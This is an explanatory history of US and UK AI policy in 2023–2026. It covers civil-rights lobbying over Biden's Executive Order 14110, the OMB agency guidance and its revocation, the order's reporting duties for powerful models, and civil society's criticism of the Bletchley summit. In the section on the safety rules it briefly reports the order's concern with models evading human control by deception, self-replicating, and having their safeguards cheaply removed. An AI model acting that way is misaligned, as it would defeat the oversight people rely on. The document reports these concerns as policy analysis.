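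Several provisions of the order match what the organisations asked for. The nine groups had suggested "a new White House Council on AI", and Biden created a White House AI Council. Givens had raised contractors' hiring software, and Biden ordered guidance on it. The ACLU had complained about tenant screening and predictive policing, and both appear in section 7. The council is probably the provision most likely to show their direct influence, because its name and function are so close to what the nine groups suggested. But presidents often set up councils to coordinate their agencies, and Biden already had one on gender policy.

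The most important provision, binding rules for agencies, has a much clearer origin elsewhere. The White House had announced the OMB guidance in early May, before the meeting with Harris and before any of these letters. The ACLU itself pointed out that a 2020 law already required OMB to set policies on agencies' use of AI, including ways to find and reduce discriminatory effects. The drafters also openly took several of the minimum practices, such as public consultation and human review of adverse decisions, from the Blueprint.

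The requests that went well beyond those plans mostly failed. Biden did not make the whole Blueprint binding, extend it to grantees, include national security or limit data collection. He put some of the Blueprint's practices into the OMB guidance, which is close to the compromise that more than 60 groups had called insufficient in September. The lobbying may have added practices to that selection or made them stricter, and officials who wanted strong rules could point to the groups' support when others objected. Showing that the lobbying had this effect would require comparing an earlier draft of the order with the final one.

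Biden's executive order combined civil-rights provisions with reporting rules for the developers of the most powerful models, so the civil-rights provisions did not depend on weakening the order's response to catastrophic risk.

### The groups' verdicts

On the day Biden signed the order, Wiley said in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023) that she was "gratified" that officials had taken civil-rights concerns seriously. She described the order as a way to "animate" the Blueprint's principles inside the government, but warned that it must not be the only step. She wanted Congress to pass a law covering "unintentional, group based harms".

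Alondra Nelson applauded the order in the same statement. Her praise is not an independent judgement, because she had led the development of the Blueprint in the White House and was now a senior adviser to Wiley, whose coalition lobbied to make the Blueprint binding.

Progressive Hub quoted one critic who warned that the order would fail to address the biggest threats to civil rights without real limits on how the police use AI. Demand Progress, which had signed the September letter, praised Biden's leadership. Harris took up similar themes in London on 1 November. On 10 November, the Tech Oversight Project (2023) and more than 15 allies thanked her for addressing "the AI harms of today" over what they regarded as the industry's talking points, and they also commended the order.

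Advocates have reason to praise a president who has granted some of their demands, because they hope to meet with him again, so their praise is weak evidence that the order was strong. The coalition had asked for considerably more in September, so the praise better indicates what it was willing to accept.

### The final guidance and the waivers

OMB published its draft guidance on 1 November 2023 and took comments until 5 December. The coalition submitted its comments on the last day, in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Request for Public Comment on Draft Memorandum* (2023). It thought the draft put the Blueprint's principles into practice across agencies, and it spent much of the submission asking OMB not to weaken the existing provisions. It also asked for improvements, including rules that clearly covered federal grants, more attention to disabled people, and tighter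 control of waivers. The groups argued that an agency's chief AI officer had too much power to grant waivers. They wanted waivers to expire, and agencies to tell the public about each one and allow an appeal to another senior official.

In *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) answered the 208 comments it had received. In response to concerns about waivers, it now required the AI officer to certify every year that each waiver was still valid and to publish a summary with the reasons. It did not add an expiry date or an appeal. The new requirement is the clearest evidence of the campaign's influence, because officials attributed it to the comments. However, OMB did not name the commenters, and others had made the same request.

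OMB replied that it had to exempt national security systems because Biden's order had excluded them and left them to a separate memorandum. Commenters feared that police or immigration agencies might use the exemption to shield ordinary software, and OMB pointed to the legal limits on what counts as a national security system. Some commenters also wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, but it refused to commit to that in advance. Young confirmed in a footnote that agencies did not have to apply the practices to grants, so the coalition's argument that they should was rejected a second time.

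The guidance covered independent regulatory agencies, which Biden had left out of the order's definition of an agency. Young included them because Congress had done so in the 2020 law on which OMB was also relying.

Agencies then began to comply. The Small Business Administration, for example, had posted its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) on its website by early October. The minimum practices took effect on 1 December 2024, although an agency could request an extension of up to a year for a particular system.

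### Revocation and replacement

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, seven weeks after the deadline for the minimum practices. This did not immediately end the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which also rested on laws passed by Congress. OMB replaced the guidance in April, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, now lists it as defunct. The new memorandum still required agencies to assess and test "high-impact" AI before using it and to offer people a way to appeal, but it dropped the separate requirements to look for disparities between demographic groups and to let people opt out.

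Some of what the groups had wanted therefore remained in place under a president who opposed much of their agenda. Testing and appeals are useful to any agency that does not want faulty software, whatever its politics. The protections against discrimination were easier to remove because they depended on who was president.

States had meanwhile begun to pass their own AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to review and challenge these laws, and threatening states with the loss of some broadband funding. Eight civil-rights leaders responded in a joint statement from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Four of them, including Wiley, led organisations that had written to Biden in August 2023. The eight leaders objected that the order singled out state laws against algorithmic discrimination, and that it followed failed attempts to get a similar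 ban through Congress. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove one such ban, a ten-year moratorium on state regulation, from a budget bill.

The civil-rights organisations' main legal argument was that only Congress can override state laws, and that Trump had implicitly admitted this by asking his advisers to propose legislation. Their argument about the president's formal powers was strong. But a state that needs money for broadband, or does not want to fight the federal government in court, may weaken its law even if no judge strikes it down.

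In 2023 these organisations asked the president to act because Congress was slow. By the end of 2025 they were asking Congress for protections that a president could not cancel, and defending the states' right to act in the meantime. Wiley said civil-rights advocates could not accept a ban on local protections when there were hardly any federal ones.

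## How the US executive order combined both sets of risks

The civil-rights provisions were only one part of Executive Order 14110. Biden also ordered the developers of very powerful AI models to report to the government, and he assigned several departments to work on threats from biological weapons and cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure. He covered both sets of risks mainly by putting them in separate sections, which relied on different officials and different laws. Only the safety section imposed new duties on AI companies. The civil-rights provisions also led to binding rules, but those covered the government's own use of AI.

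### Which risks came first

The first sentence about AI's dangers in Biden's executive order begins with present harms and ends with national security. Biden wrote that irresponsible use could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", displace workers and stifle competition. He then set out eight principles, each with its own section of instructions.

| Principle | Section | Example of an instruction |
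|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 4 | Developers report on their most powerful models |
| Innovation and competition | 5 | Agencies make visas easier for AI specialists |
| Workers | 6 | Labor Department advises employers on job losses and monitoring |
| Equity and civil rights | 7 | Housing department explains the law on tenant screening |
| Consumers, patients and students | 8 | Health department sets up a way to track errors by medical AI |
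| Privacy | 9 | OMB reviews the personal data that agencies buy |
| Government's own use of AI | 10 | OMB writes rules for agencies |
| Leadership abroad | 11 | Commerce Department plans work on global standards |

Safety comes first among the order's principles and civil rights fourth, but this sequence doesn't clearly show which Biden thought most important. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) noted in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* that section 4, on safety, is the longest. It fills about nine of the 39 pages in the official edition, compared with about three for section 7, on civil rights, although sections 8 and 10 also deal with discrimination.

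The executive order's civil-rights principle describes damage already done in hiring, housing and healthcare, while section 4 is mostly about what AI might make possible.

### How the safety rules worked

The safety rules depend on the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model learns from broad data, generally without people labelling the examples, and has at least tens of billions of parameters. It is useful for many purposes. It also performs very well, or would after an easy modification, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of these tasks:

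- helping people without expertise to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically, against many targets;
- evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model meets the definition even if its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained the reference to easy modification in the center's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but someone could remove its safeguards for a few hundred dollars.

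The clause on evading human control is the closest Biden came to the extinction framing. He included loss of control in an official definition, alongside weapons and hacking, but did not set up a separate programme for it, as he did for biological weapons. Scharre called all three dangers "somewhat speculative", though he thought the best existing models showed early signs of the abilities involved.

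Biden then used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, to require reports from companies. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring them from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed that it intended to. The company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights, and explain how it protected the training and the weights from attack. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, and what it had done about the problems they found.

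NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for these tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Scharre also pointed out that companies did not need approval before releasing a model, and that Biden had not settled what would happen if officials thought a company's precautions were inadequate.

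The four subjects do not include bias, although the order's definition of red-teaming includes looking for "discriminatory outputs". In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would test for bias and discrimination as well as for dangers very similar to those four, including weapons, hacking and self-replication. The order made much of that promise a legal duty, but left out the part about present harms.

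The Commerce Department could set its own reporting thresholds. Until it did, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Leaked information suggested that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a fifth as many. According to Scharre, officials had wanted to cover future systems but not existing ones. He wrote that the computation used for large models was doubling about every ten months, and at that rate it would grow fivefold in just under two years.

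Tim Fist, also of CNAS, thought the much lower threshold for biological models made sense, because a specialised model can be dangerous without being large. He cited research from the previous year in which scientists ran a drug-discovery system "in reverse".

Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster in a single data centre that had fast internal connections and could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Fist calculated that a cluster of this capacity would need around 50,000 of the best AI chips then available. Running at a typical 30% of its capacity, it would perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. A developer could avoid reporting the cluster by training for longer on a smaller one, but would still have to report the model.

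Foreign developers who rented American computers could avoid being reported more easily. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with dangerous hacking abilities. Fist noticed that, at first, the rules would apply only if both the model and the cluster passed their thresholds, so a customer could train an equally powerful model unreported by doing it more slowly on a smaller cluster.

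### The biological measures

Biden was most specific about biological weapons. He gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction and to recommend rules for the models involved. The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biological risks from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

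Biden also wanted companies that sell custom-made DNA to check their customers' orders. The White House science office would write a framework for screening the genetic sequences and the people requesting them. Agencies that fund life sciences research would then require their grantees to buy DNA only from companies that followed the framework.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who opposed trying to contain AI itself, recommended the same kind of screening the day after Biden signed the order. The measure therefore suited both people who feared catastrophe and some of their best-known critics.

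### What a word search can show

The words most closely associated with the extinction framing do not appear in the order, but civil rights terms are common.

| Term | Appearances | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | |
| Existential | 0 | |
| Catastrophic | 0 | |
| Bias | 8 | "Biases" appears once more |
| Discrimination | 20 | "Nondiscrimination" appears five more times |
| Equity | 9 | One is the legal phrase "at law or in equity" |
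| Civil rights | 17 | One more has a hyphen |

Biden's order did not take up the language of the extinction statement, which Sunak had quoted in full four days earlier. But it still addressed catastrophe. The abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) appears nine times, and an attack with such weapons could kill a great many people. Lawyers also had a practical reason to avoid "existential", since a company can test whether its model helps someone make a virus but would not know how to report an existential risk.

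High counts are also a poor measure of importance. Seven of the 17 appearances of "civil rights" are in the names or descriptions of government offices. Two of the eight appearances of "bias" are in a passage that only encourages two regulators to consider acting. "Self-replication" appears once, but in a requirement that was binding on companies.

### Which side got the stronger powers

| Kind of power | Catastrophic and security risks | Discrimination and other present harms |
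|---|---|---|
| Duty on companies | Report powerful models and large clusters | No new duty |
| Duty on agencies | Assess weapons risks and write testing guidelines | Follow minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety |
| Condition on federal money | Researchers must buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders | No new condition |
| Encouragement | Independent regulators consider making infrastructure security guidance compulsory | Housing and finance regulators consider requiring checks for bias |

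The safety provisions had more power over private companies. Biden also told officials to work towards making security guidelines compulsory for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. He proposed nothing similar for companies whose software screens tenants or job applicants, beyond explaining and enforcing laws that already applied to them.

The civil-rights rules were stricter where they applied. Under the OMB guidance that followed, an agency had to stop using software that could not meet the minimum practices. An AI company had to report an alarming test result to the government but could still release the model.

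The order's different treatment of companies may reflect the laws available to Biden rather than greater concern about catastrophe. The Defense Production Act let him demand information for national defence, and he had no equally convenient law for demanding tests for bias. His conditions on federal grants are harder to explain this way. Civil-rights groups had asked him to make grant recipients follow the AI Bill of Rights. He did not, but he did require scientists with federal grants for biological research to buy from careful DNA suppliers. A defender of the order could answer that the law already forbade recipients of federal money to discriminate, whereas no law made scientists use such suppliers. But the groups wanted recipients to test their software before it harmed anyone, and a ban on discrimination does not ensure that.

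Biden also hoped to use the government's purchasing to influence companies. South China Morning Post's *Biden to sign executive order requiring companies building powerful AI models* reported that the draft relied on the government being an important customer for suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon. Suppliers might then sell the improved products to other customers too, as the civil-rights groups had hoped. This was probably the civil-rights provisions' best chance of changing private behaviour, but it depended on companies not making a separate version for the government.

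The order expressed support for trade unions but backed it with weak measures. Biden wrote that all workers needed "a seat at the table", including through collective bargaining, and he told the Labor Department to consult unions when it wrote advice for employers. Agencies then had to consider encouraging people to follow that advice.

The order did a little to address worries about regulatory capture. Its reporting thresholds spared small developers, and Biden told agencies to stop dominant firms from using their control of chips, computing power and data to disadvantage competitors. But he could only encourage the Federal Trade Commission, an independent regulator, to consider using its powers.

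### What the drafters' accounts add

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work on the order, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. The organisation, which campaigns on children's use of media, later hired him, so it had a reason to emphasise his role.

Both camps had access to the President. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden had questioned technology executives and civil-society advocates at several gatherings, and that his Cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. On the Thursday before he signed, he and his aides spent 70 minutes on the final text in a meeting scheduled for 30 minutes.

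Reed said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" and had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog. Biden had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and Reed told reporters that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". Fortune (2023) concluded that the film had helped to inspire the order. But the White House had announced in July that it was preparing the order, probably before Biden saw the film, so the film at most added to his concern. Reed's examples include a present harm and a fictional catastrophe, but in these remarks he did not credit the open letters or the people who objected to them.

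Aides said that former President Obama had helped write the policy (Landers and Barr, 2023, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*). The signed order does not record who suggested which sentence, so similar wording elsewhere can only suggest who influenced it.

The pause letter has a fairly good claim to have influenced the order's safety provisions. Its signatories had asked governments to track highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, and seven months later Biden ordered companies to report both. The dates fit, and this pair of requests is more distinctive than a general call for safety. However, the order did not include a pause, and by October many other people were recommending that governments monitor computing power.

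Dario Amodei of Anthropic may have influenced the biological provisions. He told a Senate committee in July that AI could greatly speed up work on biological weapons within two or three years. Bill Drexel of CNAS mentioned this warning when discussing the order and thought the government was taking the threat very seriously. Amodei had signed the extinction statement, but his warning to the senators was about people misusing AI, so a security official could accept it without believing AI might escape control.

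Senator Ted Cruz, who opposed the order, later suggested another source. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he claimed that Biden had adopted all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND, a research organisation that often advises the government, made to senators on 19 September 2023. Cruz told readers to compare the testimony with the order but did not list the matching passages. Even a perfect match would not show that the drafters took their ideas from Alstott, since he testified only six weeks before Biden signed.

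The White House had employed specialists in AI and security well before the letters appeared. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, then a White House official, recruited Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2021 or 2022. The centre had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also paid for AI fellows in Congress. Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and in June 2023 he became Biden's special adviser on AI. He told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

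Critics of Open Philanthropy see a donor's influence in this history. The documents show who hired Buchanan and that the federal government reimbursed his salary, but they do not show that a donor told him what to recommend. They matter more for timing, because a White House that was already controlling exports of AI chips did not need an open letter to learn that computing power was important.

### The equity policy that came before

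The main rival explanation for the civil-rights provisions is that Biden applied his existing equity policy to AI. He signed an order on racial equity on his first day in office in 2021, and another, which covered discrimination by algorithms, on 16 February 2023, five weeks before the pause letter.

The executive order cites the earlier policies it built on. Its civil-rights principle cites the February order and the AI Bill of Rights as steps it builds on. Its instructions on criminal justice are based partly on a 2022 order about policing, and its instructions to civil-rights offices partly on one that President Carter signed in 1980. Even its rules for agencies refer to an order on trustworthy AI that Trump signed in December 2020.

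Parts of Section 4 also draw on earlier policy. Its rules for cloud companies extend an order that Trump signed the day before he left office in 2021, and its testing guidelines build on NIST's existing framework for managing AI risks. But the drafters cited no earlier AI policy for the duty to report powerful models or for the thresholds that triggered it. For these, they could draw only on the voluntary promises that the companies had made in July 2023.

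The earlier policy therefore explains most of the civil-rights provisions but much less of the safety provisions. If the arguments of 2023 changed the order, they probably did more to add catastrophic risks than present harms. Present harms were on the White House's list first, which makes it harder to credit the objectors with the order's balance. Their pressure could still have kept those harms there while officials were busy with newer fears, but nobody who worked on the order seems to have said publicly that the civil-rights provisions were at risk of being dropped.

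### How people received it

Both camps found something to praise in the order. Maya Wiley welcomed its civil-rights provisions, Yoshua Bengio called it an important first step, and Narayanan and his co-authors thought it was good for open models on balance. The most hostile responses came from people who wanted less regulation, such as Andrew Ng and the investors at Andreessen Horowitz.

Several observers doubted that the order would achieve as much as Biden hoped. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation saw "a huge gap between goals and reality", quoted in ITIF's *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI* (2023). The Markup (2023), a news site that investigates technology, called the order broad but limited by a gap in federal law. American Security Project's *Biden’s AI Safety Plan* criticized Biden for leaving the important decisions to groups of experts who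 would meet later. That criticism fits much of section 4, where agencies first had to write guidelines or reports, but it fits the reporting duty less well because that duty had working thresholds from the start.

Cruz attacked the safety provisions as a plan to control speech and protect established AI companies. His attack combined a conservative complaint about censorship with the regulatory capture argument that open-source advocates had used. His evidence for the censorship charge was weak, because the reporting duty covered weapons, hacking and self-replication, not political opinions.

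### What survived its revocation

The Senate Commerce Committee letter also quotes an April 2024 RAND paper, in which two researchers warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and recommended that Congress legislate. Congress had not done so when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and undo anything that conflicted with his aim of American dominance in AI.

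The duty to report powerful models ended with the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version in September 2024 but had not completed it. Finished work was harder to cancel, since companies could keep using the guidelines NIST had published. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within NIST to carry out part of the work, also survived. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

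The security work was more likely to outlast Biden than the protections against discrimination, because a president hostile to his equity policy could still want protection from biological weapons. OMB had dropped the protections against discrimination in April.

Debate over what the government should require of the most powerful AI developers resumed in 2026. In May, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had helped talk him out of signing a new order, although many of his supporters favoured regulating AI. According to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence on government, the abandoned order would have regulated frontier models, and Trump later revived it with softer requirements.

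## Civil society and the agenda of the Bletchley summit

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including British unions and campaigners, told Rishi Sunak that his AI summit had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. They were right that no trade union had a place at the summit. Their complaint about the agenda was only partly fair, because officials had already added a session on elections, crime and inequality, although it covered only frontier AI.

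### The scope that ministers chose

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit. Guests would try to agree on the risks of frontier AI and on how countries should cooperate. They would also discuss what companies should do to make their models safer, look for research to share, and show how safe AI could do good. Officials gave only one example of a danger, that AI might spread information useful for making a biological weapon.

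Later that month, UK officials explained the scope in more detail in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the summit. They chose to focus on misuse, such as using AI to carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and on loss of control over advanced systems that do not share human values and intentions. They left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other forums, including the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, and to each country's own policies. Officials wrote that they did not mean to minimise these risks, only to avoid duplicating work.

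The officials' definition of safety would have allowed a much wider agenda. It covered preventing and reducing any harm from AI, including psychological or economic harm to one person, so it applied to a worker who lost her job because of a faulty algorithm. Officials left such cases out because they thought other bodies should discuss them.

The organisers also restricted the kinds of AI that guests would discuss. According to Rachel Coldicutt, who writes a newsletter about technology and society, the official diagram of the scope included frontier models and specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, but excluded low-risk specialised systems and less advanced general models. Software that scores loan applicants would probably have fallen outside the scope, however biased it was.

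Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, had already criticized the term "frontier model" in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes him calling it a "moving-target term" that excludes existing models from regulation. His criticism applies to the definition that four AI companies had just adopted, which covered only models more capable than any then available. The British definition also covered models that matched the best ones, so it included GPT-4, but only until better models appeared, even if millions of people went on using it.

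The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, argued on a podcast that international discussions had not yet included in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* replied that many well-funded organisations, often with links to technology companies, already worked on catastrophic risks. That was true of research institutes, but Donelan was talking about governments. She could have added that China belonged to neither the G7 nor the OECD. On 26 October, Sunak gave the simpler reason that people need not lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

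By then the agenda had grown. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, published with that speech, also promised discussions of election disruption, bias, crime and online safety. Chatham House's *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) points out that the programme referred to "global inequalities" but did not mention gender, although AI recruitment tools had already recommended fewer women for jobs.

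### Who was on the guest list

Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, announced in early October that about 100 guests would attend. He expected them to be split roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but he intended to invite only companies "building the most powerful models", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). He denied that this would "pull up the drawbridge" behind them, and said the aim was to scrutinise companies whose systems might be dangerous.

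The UK government published the final list of attending organisations on the eve of the summit. It names 120 but does not show how many people each one sent.

| Group | Organisations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Royal Society, RAND, Algorithmic Justice League |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Tencent, techUK |
| Governments other than Britain's | 27 | United States, China, Kenya |
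| International organisations | 7 | OECD, UNESCO |

Companies did not outnumber academia and civil society, but that category is very broad. Most of its members are universities, academies and research institutes, and it also includes the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder that Clifford chaired. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States.

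The invited organisations included several well-known critics of the extinction framing, among them the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. Organisations that took extinction seriously were also invited, such as the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, the technology writer Stephanie Hare exaggerated when she called civil society "noticeably absent", but some of the groups she named were indeed missing, above all trade unions.

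Lack of space is a poor explanation for leaving unions out. Despite Clifford's rule about powerful models, officials invited Sony, Salesforce and the defence company Helsing, none of which was a leading developer of general-purpose AI. They could probably also have invited the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most large British unions belong.

### The letter to Sunak

The TUC wrote the letter of 30 October with two campaign groups. Connected by Data wants communities to have more say over data and AI, and the Open Rights Group defends privacy and free expression online. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists the main signatories, including Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and union federations from several continents. The International Trade Union Confederation alone had 191 million members, according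 to Computer Weekly, though that figure doesn't measure how many of them had a view on the summit.

Some signatories had held advisory roles in government AI policy. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, which used to advise ministers, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, had been interim chair of the advisory board of the government's data ethics centre. The Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* also mentions members of the House of Lords. AI Now and Mozilla signed even though they were going to Bletchley.

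#### The complaint about exclusion

The signatories told Sunak that he had "marginalised" affected communities and workers, and that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited". The guest list supports both claims. The coordinators were less careful in their own comments, which the TUC published with the letter. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said the government had excluded "critical expert and activist voices", although the guest list included AI Now, one of the industry's best-known critics. Kate Bell of the TUC had a stronger case when she said that unions lacked proper representation while AI was already helping to decide "who gets fired".

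Officials could answer that they had listened to people elsewhere. Donelan had met civil-society groups in late August, and the UK government counted 24 events before the summit, with ministers at most of them. People at these events raised deepfakes, bias and job losses, and some feared that complex rules would favour large technology companies over small ones. But officials did not try to find out how many participants held each view. The first four official partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, a technology trade association. A worker or union could speak at such an event without having any part in what governments later agreed.

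#### The complaint about remote risks

The signatories also called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about the existential risks of frontier AI. They wanted attention for people fired by an algorithm or judged by a lender on their postcode. They also mentioned biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and small businesses and artists losing out to a few large companies. Like Janet Haven in Washington that December, they argued that addressing present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

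This complaint overlooks misuse, which was half of the official scope and includes cyberattacks that criminals were already carrying out. The signatories also did not mention the session on social risks that officials had added to the programme. But that session could not satisfy them, because it was about frontier AI. The police forces and lenders in their examples often use specialised software that is far from the frontier, which the session would hardly cover.

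#### The demands

The letter's only real demand was that people exposed to AI's harms have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. The signatories proposed no particular law, regulator or right for ministers to accept or refuse. American civil-rights groups had sent Biden a list of proposed rules in August, but Sunak received this letter only two days before the summit began.

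It therefore came too late to change the guest list or prompt the session on social risks. Criticism earlier in the autumn might have prompted the session, since officials announced the narrow scope in September and had widened it by late October. They said the events before the summit had "helped shape the conversation", but did not attribute the new session to anyone.

The Financial Times was the first to cover the letter, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), and Connected by Data was pleased with how the arguments spread.

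### What happened outside Bletchley Park

The AI Fringe was a week of public events in London and around the country, from 30 October to 3 November. Its organisers wanted to discuss topics beyond frontier AI and include a wider range of people. Its partners included Google DeepMind, Accenture and techUK as well as Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Several of them also had places at Bletchley, so the Fringe was not an opposition summit.

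In a paper that the AI Fringe published afterwards, the civil-society organisations asked for an Act of Parliament that would let regulators demand information about AI systems and enforce their decisions. They thought voluntary codes like those governments discussed at Bletchley did not make companies put safety first. The industry contributors made a mild version of the distraction argument, writing that talk of exceptional future scenarios draws attention away from AI's effects on daily life. They wanted ministers to address those effects first because worried people might not adopt AI.

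Connected by Data also ran a People's Panel on AI at the Fringe. It brought together 11 members of the public from across the country, most of whom knew little about AI. Over four days they attended talks at the British Library, questioned experts, tried generative AI tools and discussed what they had learned with professional facilitators. They made seven recommendations:

1. A global body to govern AI, with citizens, impartial experts and governments from every part of the world, including poorer countries.
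2. A British system of governance in which citizens help to make decisions, after hearing evidence from scientists, companies and others.
3. Education about AI at school, at work and in the community, covering both its risks and its opportunities.
4. Training for people whose jobs change, perhaps with money from a tax on employers.
5. A continuing national conversation, including a permanent role for the panel.
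6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Openness from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" that investigators could examine after something went wrong.

The panel members argued that they should have a say because citizens already make life-changing decisions on juries. They also wanted laws with penalties, and one asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?"

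The panel's eleven members could not speak for the whole country, and they did not agree on everything. Connected by Data had also helped to write the letter to Sunak, so it had an interest in showing that the public deserved a bigger role. But the panel's views went beyond the campaigners' complaints. A facilitator reported that several members became less afraid of AI during the week, and the panel's hopes for 2028 included better cancer research and less time on screens. Its first recommendation, a global body, would also suit many people who fear extinction, since such a body could deal with catastrophic risks as well as everyday ones.

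On the summit's opening day, ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, criticised Britain's domestic record and called on the government to stop and reverse its use of mass surveillance. The policing minister was urging forces to double their use of face-recognition software to search stored images, while the biometrics and surveillance commissioner warned of an "omni-surveillance" society. ARTICLE 19 hinted that ministers had chosen their guests to avoid criticism of surveillance. It gave no evidence of that motive, and the presence of AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League counts against the suggestion.

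Some of those who attended the summit agreed with much of the letter. AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* lists twelve signatories from among the organisations and individuals who attended, including Alondra Nelson and Deborah Raji. They asked governments to enforce existing laws and add new ones on independent testing, liability and redress. They also wanted researchers to study AI where people use it, not only in laboratories. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, signed too. The twelve admitted that they were too few to represent everyone AI affects.

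### The government's defence

Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department, defended the summit to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Mian said that the division between groups worried about present risks and those worried about existential risks was "massively oversold", and that the guests did not all belong to one camp. He was right about the guests, but his answer did not explain why they included no unions.

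Clifford told the committee that he considered bias a safety risk. Contrary to some reports, he said, officials had shown guests an example of it, in which an AI model gave less ambitious advice when a user's questions suggested that he or she was working class. This was a good example of a present harm from an advanced model, but it fits poorly with the September decision to leave bias to other forums.

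Clifford's evidence suggests a diplomatic reason for the narrow agenda. He said big questions remained after the negotiations about open-source models, the concentration of AI development in a few countries, and whether safety should include discrimination and unequal economic effects. Britain wanted 28 governments, including China's, to sign a declaration, and they could agree more easily about biological weapons than about fairness. This was a reasonable way to plan a first meeting, but it meant that governments put off the hard question of fairness, which mattered a great deal to the people who were not there.

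The argument that other bodies already handled bias and rights was strongest internationally. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, which Britain signed in September 2024. The argument was weaker within Britain, where ministers had chosen not to pass new AI laws. Connected by Data noted that a parliamentary committee and others criticised the lack of AI regulation in the King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws a few days after the summit. Governments also had existing forums for biological weapons and cybercrime, yet the summit's agenda still included those subjects.

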